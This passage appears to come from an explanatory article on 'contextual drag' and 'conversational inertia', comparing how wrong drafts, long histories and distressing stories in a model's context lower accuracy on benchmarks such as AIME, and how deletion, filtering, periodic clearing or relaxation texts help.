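| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

Drag was severe in most of the open models and mild in the strongest ones. GPT-5's loss of 5.8 points amounts to 12 of its 208 attempts. On another of the mathematics sets, one wrong draft made no difference to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 99.4% with and without it. (Gemini 3 Pro's three AIME 2025 figures are identical to those printed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so one set may be a copying error.)

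Commitment can't explain the fall in GPT-OSS-20B's score, because other models wrote all the AIME 2025 drafts. Length isn't a good explanation either, because GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.6% with a correct draft in the same place, well above its score with no draft.

### Measuring how closely a solution follows the draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether models reuse a draft's reasoning. The player must combine four whole numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number once. We can draw any such expression as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The distance between two trees is the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one node.

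Take the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, and suppose the wrong draft is

$$6\times 4+3-2=25$$

Changing the minus sign to a plus gives another incorrect tree, at distance 1. The correct solution 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) is at distance 3, since we have to relabel the final minus as a multiplication, remove the plus, and add a minus that joins 3 and 2. Another correct solution, 3 × 4 + 6 × 2, is at distance 5.

The models' solutions were closer to the wrong draft when they had read it than when they hadn't. This held even when the prompt said the draft was wrong, and also when Cheng and colleagues removed a line that had allowed models to reuse sound ideas from it. A short distance isn't necessarily a fault, since 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) keeps the useful half of the draft above. But the results show that a draft can shape the structure of a solution even when the model has been told not to trust the draft's answer.

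### Labelling the draft and checking it

Labelling the draft as wrong is the equivalent of a warning. The prompt said repeatedly, in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and told the model not to copy it. The table gives the percentage of AIME 2025 problems solved with one wrong draft in the context. The last column covers only attempts in which the model correctly called an unlabelled draft wrong.

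| Model | No draft | Told to check | Not told to check | Labelled wrong | Model called it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 46.6 | 17.7 | 43.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 34.1 | 70.9 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8 | 52.4 | 46.6 | 56.2 | 83.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 19.2 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 46.9 | 53.7 |

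The label helped the Nemotron and Qwen models recover part of their loss, but it had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did far worse with it than without it. On the general-knowledge questions, five of these six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Those questions are multiple choice, so the label rules out one option.

GPT-OSS-20B's drop to 18.8% seems to depend mostly on the instruction to check the draft, because the model scored 46.6% when the prompt left that instruction out. The 18.8% score, the most striking figure in the study, therefore overstates the effect of a wrong draft that a user simply leaves in the conversation. Even without the instruction, though, the draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on the science questions from 47.0% to 26.7%. The instruction helped other models, such as Nemotron-32B, which scored 49.4% on the science questions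 when told to check and 39.4% when not.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the selection behind the last column favours high scores, probably because a model spots errors more often on problems it understands well. GPT-OSS-20B's result is more informative than the gains, because the model still scored lower than it did with no draft, despite this advantage. On the science questions, it solved only 25.0% after correctly rejecting the draft, compared with 44.8% of the same questions with no draft.

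GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell over successive rounds of revising its own latest answer. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts when the model started from scratch each time and the researchers took the most common answer.

### Filtering drafts and retraining the model

The better of the two clean-up methods that Cheng and colleagues tried was filtering, which has three steps:

1. The model reads only the problem and writes a general strategy.
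2. It reads the draft and keeps only the steps that are correct and fit the strategy.
3. It solves the problem with the filtered draft in the context.

The filtering prompts did not tell the model to check the draft, so the fair baseline is the original draft without that instruction. Against that baseline, filtering raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the science questions from 26.7% to 43.7% and Qwen3-8B's from 18.8% to 45.3%. With no draft, they scored 47.0% and 47.8%. Across six models and eight tasks, scores were lower with a filtered draft than with no draft in 29 of 48 comparisons. Filtering also at least doubled the compute used, so deleting the draft would often have given better results with less compute.

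They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 worked examples. In half, the draft was wrong, and the example rejected it and continued with a solution written without it. In the other half, the draft was right, and the example reused its answer. Like Chen, Zhang and colleagues' training against single-message answers, this uses the model's fresh reasoning as the target.

With a wrong draft, the trained model improved from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. With a correct draft, its AIME 2025 score fell from 73.6% to 49.0%. If training gains *G* points on wrong drafts and loses *L* points on correct ones, it pays off only when the share of wrong drafts is above

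$$\frac{L}{L+G}=\frac{24.5}{24.5+1.9}\approx 93\%$$

For AIME 2024, the threshold is about 49%. A developer would need to know how often the drafts are wrong before deciding whether to train a model this way.

### Breaks and cleared turns

In 2009, Sio and Ormerod combined 117 studies of breaks during problem solving and found that, on average, people did better after a break. One explanation is that the wrong approach fades from memory during the break. A pause alone doesn't remove that approach from a model's context, so the developer has to remove it.

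Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, compared ways to reduce an agent's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies, which they call "conversational inertia". Their agents worked through eight environments, including mazes, web shopping and household tasks, by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result.

They compared four ways of handling the history. The first kept everything, and the second kept only the latest six rounds. The third let the history grow to 12 rounds, cut it back to the latest one, and let it grow again. The fourth did the same but replaced the deleted rounds with summaries. The table gives each method's average score across the eight environments.

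| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, clearing the history worked as well as summarising it, so most of the benefit of summaries probably came from the deletion that accompanied them. Periodic clearing also did better than keeping the latest six rounds, although the average history length was about the same. Wan and colleagues illustrate one reason with a maze, where they started the agent from the same position with either a good or a bad example of four moves in its history. The bad example went right, left, right, left. After it, an agent that kept the latest six rounds scored 3.1, while one with periodic clearing scored 32.8. The original four moves soon dropped out of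 the six-round history, but by then the agent's newer moves could be copies of them. Periodic clearing cuts the history back to a single round, which leaves much less of the loop to copy.

Wan and colleagues found that the models' attention to their own earlier replies grew steadily as the conversation got longer, while their attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable. When writing a new reply, the models attended especially to words at about the same position in earlier replies. We would expect this pattern if the models were copying.

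These attention patterns are correlational. The researchers averaged over all the attention heads in the last layer, so the measure doesn't isolate any circuit, and they say it doesn't establish a cause. The scores are better evidence that old turns do harm, since clearing them is an intervention. But clearing removes old observations along with old replies, so we can't attribute all of the harm to imitation.

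They also trained models to prefer the action they would choose with a short history over the one they would choose with a long history. With periodic clearing, this raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

### Calming texts

Relaxation exercises are meant to help an anxious person by reducing arousal, which can otherwise continue after its cause has gone. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) tried such exercises on GPT-4 in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They used the 20 questionnaire items that measure a person's current anxiety, with total scores from 20 to 80. They gave GPT-4 each item in a separate prompt, either alone, after a distressing story of about 300 words, or after a story followed by a relaxation text of similar length.

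GPT-4's average total was 30.8 with no story, 67.8 after a story, and 44.4 after a story and a relaxation text. (The individual scores printed for the last condition average 45.3.) The relaxation text that GPT-4 wrote for chatbots lowered the score most, to 35.6. A story about military trauma was the hardest to offset, with an average of 61.6 even after a relaxation text.

Because every item was a separate prompt, the score with no story is also the score GPT-4 would give if the developer deleted the story. Deletion therefore removes the whole 37-point rise, while the relaxation texts removed 23.4 points, or 63% of it:

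$$\frac{67.8-44.4}{67.8-30.8}=\frac{23.4}{37.0}\approx 0.63$$

The relaxation texts lowered GPT-4's anxiety scores more than neutral texts did, so their content mattered. But this could happen without any arousal in the model. The stories describe a traumatic experience in the first person, and a model that continues the text could rate the narrator's state. Adding a peaceful scene would then change that rating. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor, and they didn't test whether the exercises improved GPT-4's behaviour on other tasks.

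Deleting the story makes no sense when a user wants to talk about it. A therapy chatbot needs the story to respond properly, and adding a relaxation text might be useful if it improved the replies. If the same user then asks for help with a spreadsheet, the developer can handle that request in a separate context without the story.

### The cost of deletion, and advice that transfers

Clearing the history can remove information the model needs. With periodic clearing instead of the full history, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 62.0 to 54.5 on the household tasks and from 45.5 to 39.8 on web shopping. Wan and colleagues warn that clearing can cause failures when a task depends on something the agent learned much earlier.

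The contextual drag results give a rough idea of when to delete a draft. On the AIME 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 51.9% without a draft, 73.6% with a correct one and 18.8% with a wrong one. Deleting a correct draft therefore lowers the score by 21.7 points, and deleting a wrong one raises it by 33.1, so deletion is better when more than about 40% of drafts are wrong. Without the instruction to check, wrong drafts did much less damage, so the threshold would be higher.

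Summaries keep some of the information but can preserve mistakes. In a web-research test, Wan and colleagues cleared the whole history every 12 rounds. Agents that got summaries in its place answered before the step limit in 63.7% of cases, but 37.4% of those answers were right. Agents with no summaries answered early less often (29.3%), but 56.0% of their early answers were right. In 15 failed cases that the researchers examined, two thirds of the summaries had stated uncertain things as definite. Keeping the latest six rounds alongside the summaries solved most of this problem.

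Some advice for people works on models too, usually because it changes what the model reads. Hearing both sides helped GPT-4 when the two predictions it was given fell on either side of its unanchored answer. People often do well to form their own view before hearing anyone else's, and filtering uses the same order by having the model write its strategy before it reads the draft. Groups do better with independent judgements than with copied ones, and GPT-OSS-20B likewise did better with separate attempts than with repeated revision.

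| Human remedy | Why it should help people | Result on models | Closest alternative for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | They notice the influence and correct for it | "Ignore the hint" didn't reduce anchoring in GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Labelling a draft as wrong helped some models and hurt one badly | Delete the hint or draft and ask again |
| Considering the opposite | It brings contrary facts to mind | Opposing hints helped GPT-4 when they lay on either side of its unanchored answer | Put evidence from several sources in the prompt |
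| Slower thought | Deliberate checking corrects a hasty answer | Mixed results on anchoring. Checking a wrong draft helped some models and hurt others | Make separate attempts and take the most common answer |
| Pause | The wrong approach fades from memory | No effect by design if the text stays the same | Clear old turns periodically |
| Calming exercise | It reduces arousal | Relaxation texts removed 63% of the rise in GPT-4's anxiety score | Delete the distressing text, or use a separate context for unrelated tasks |
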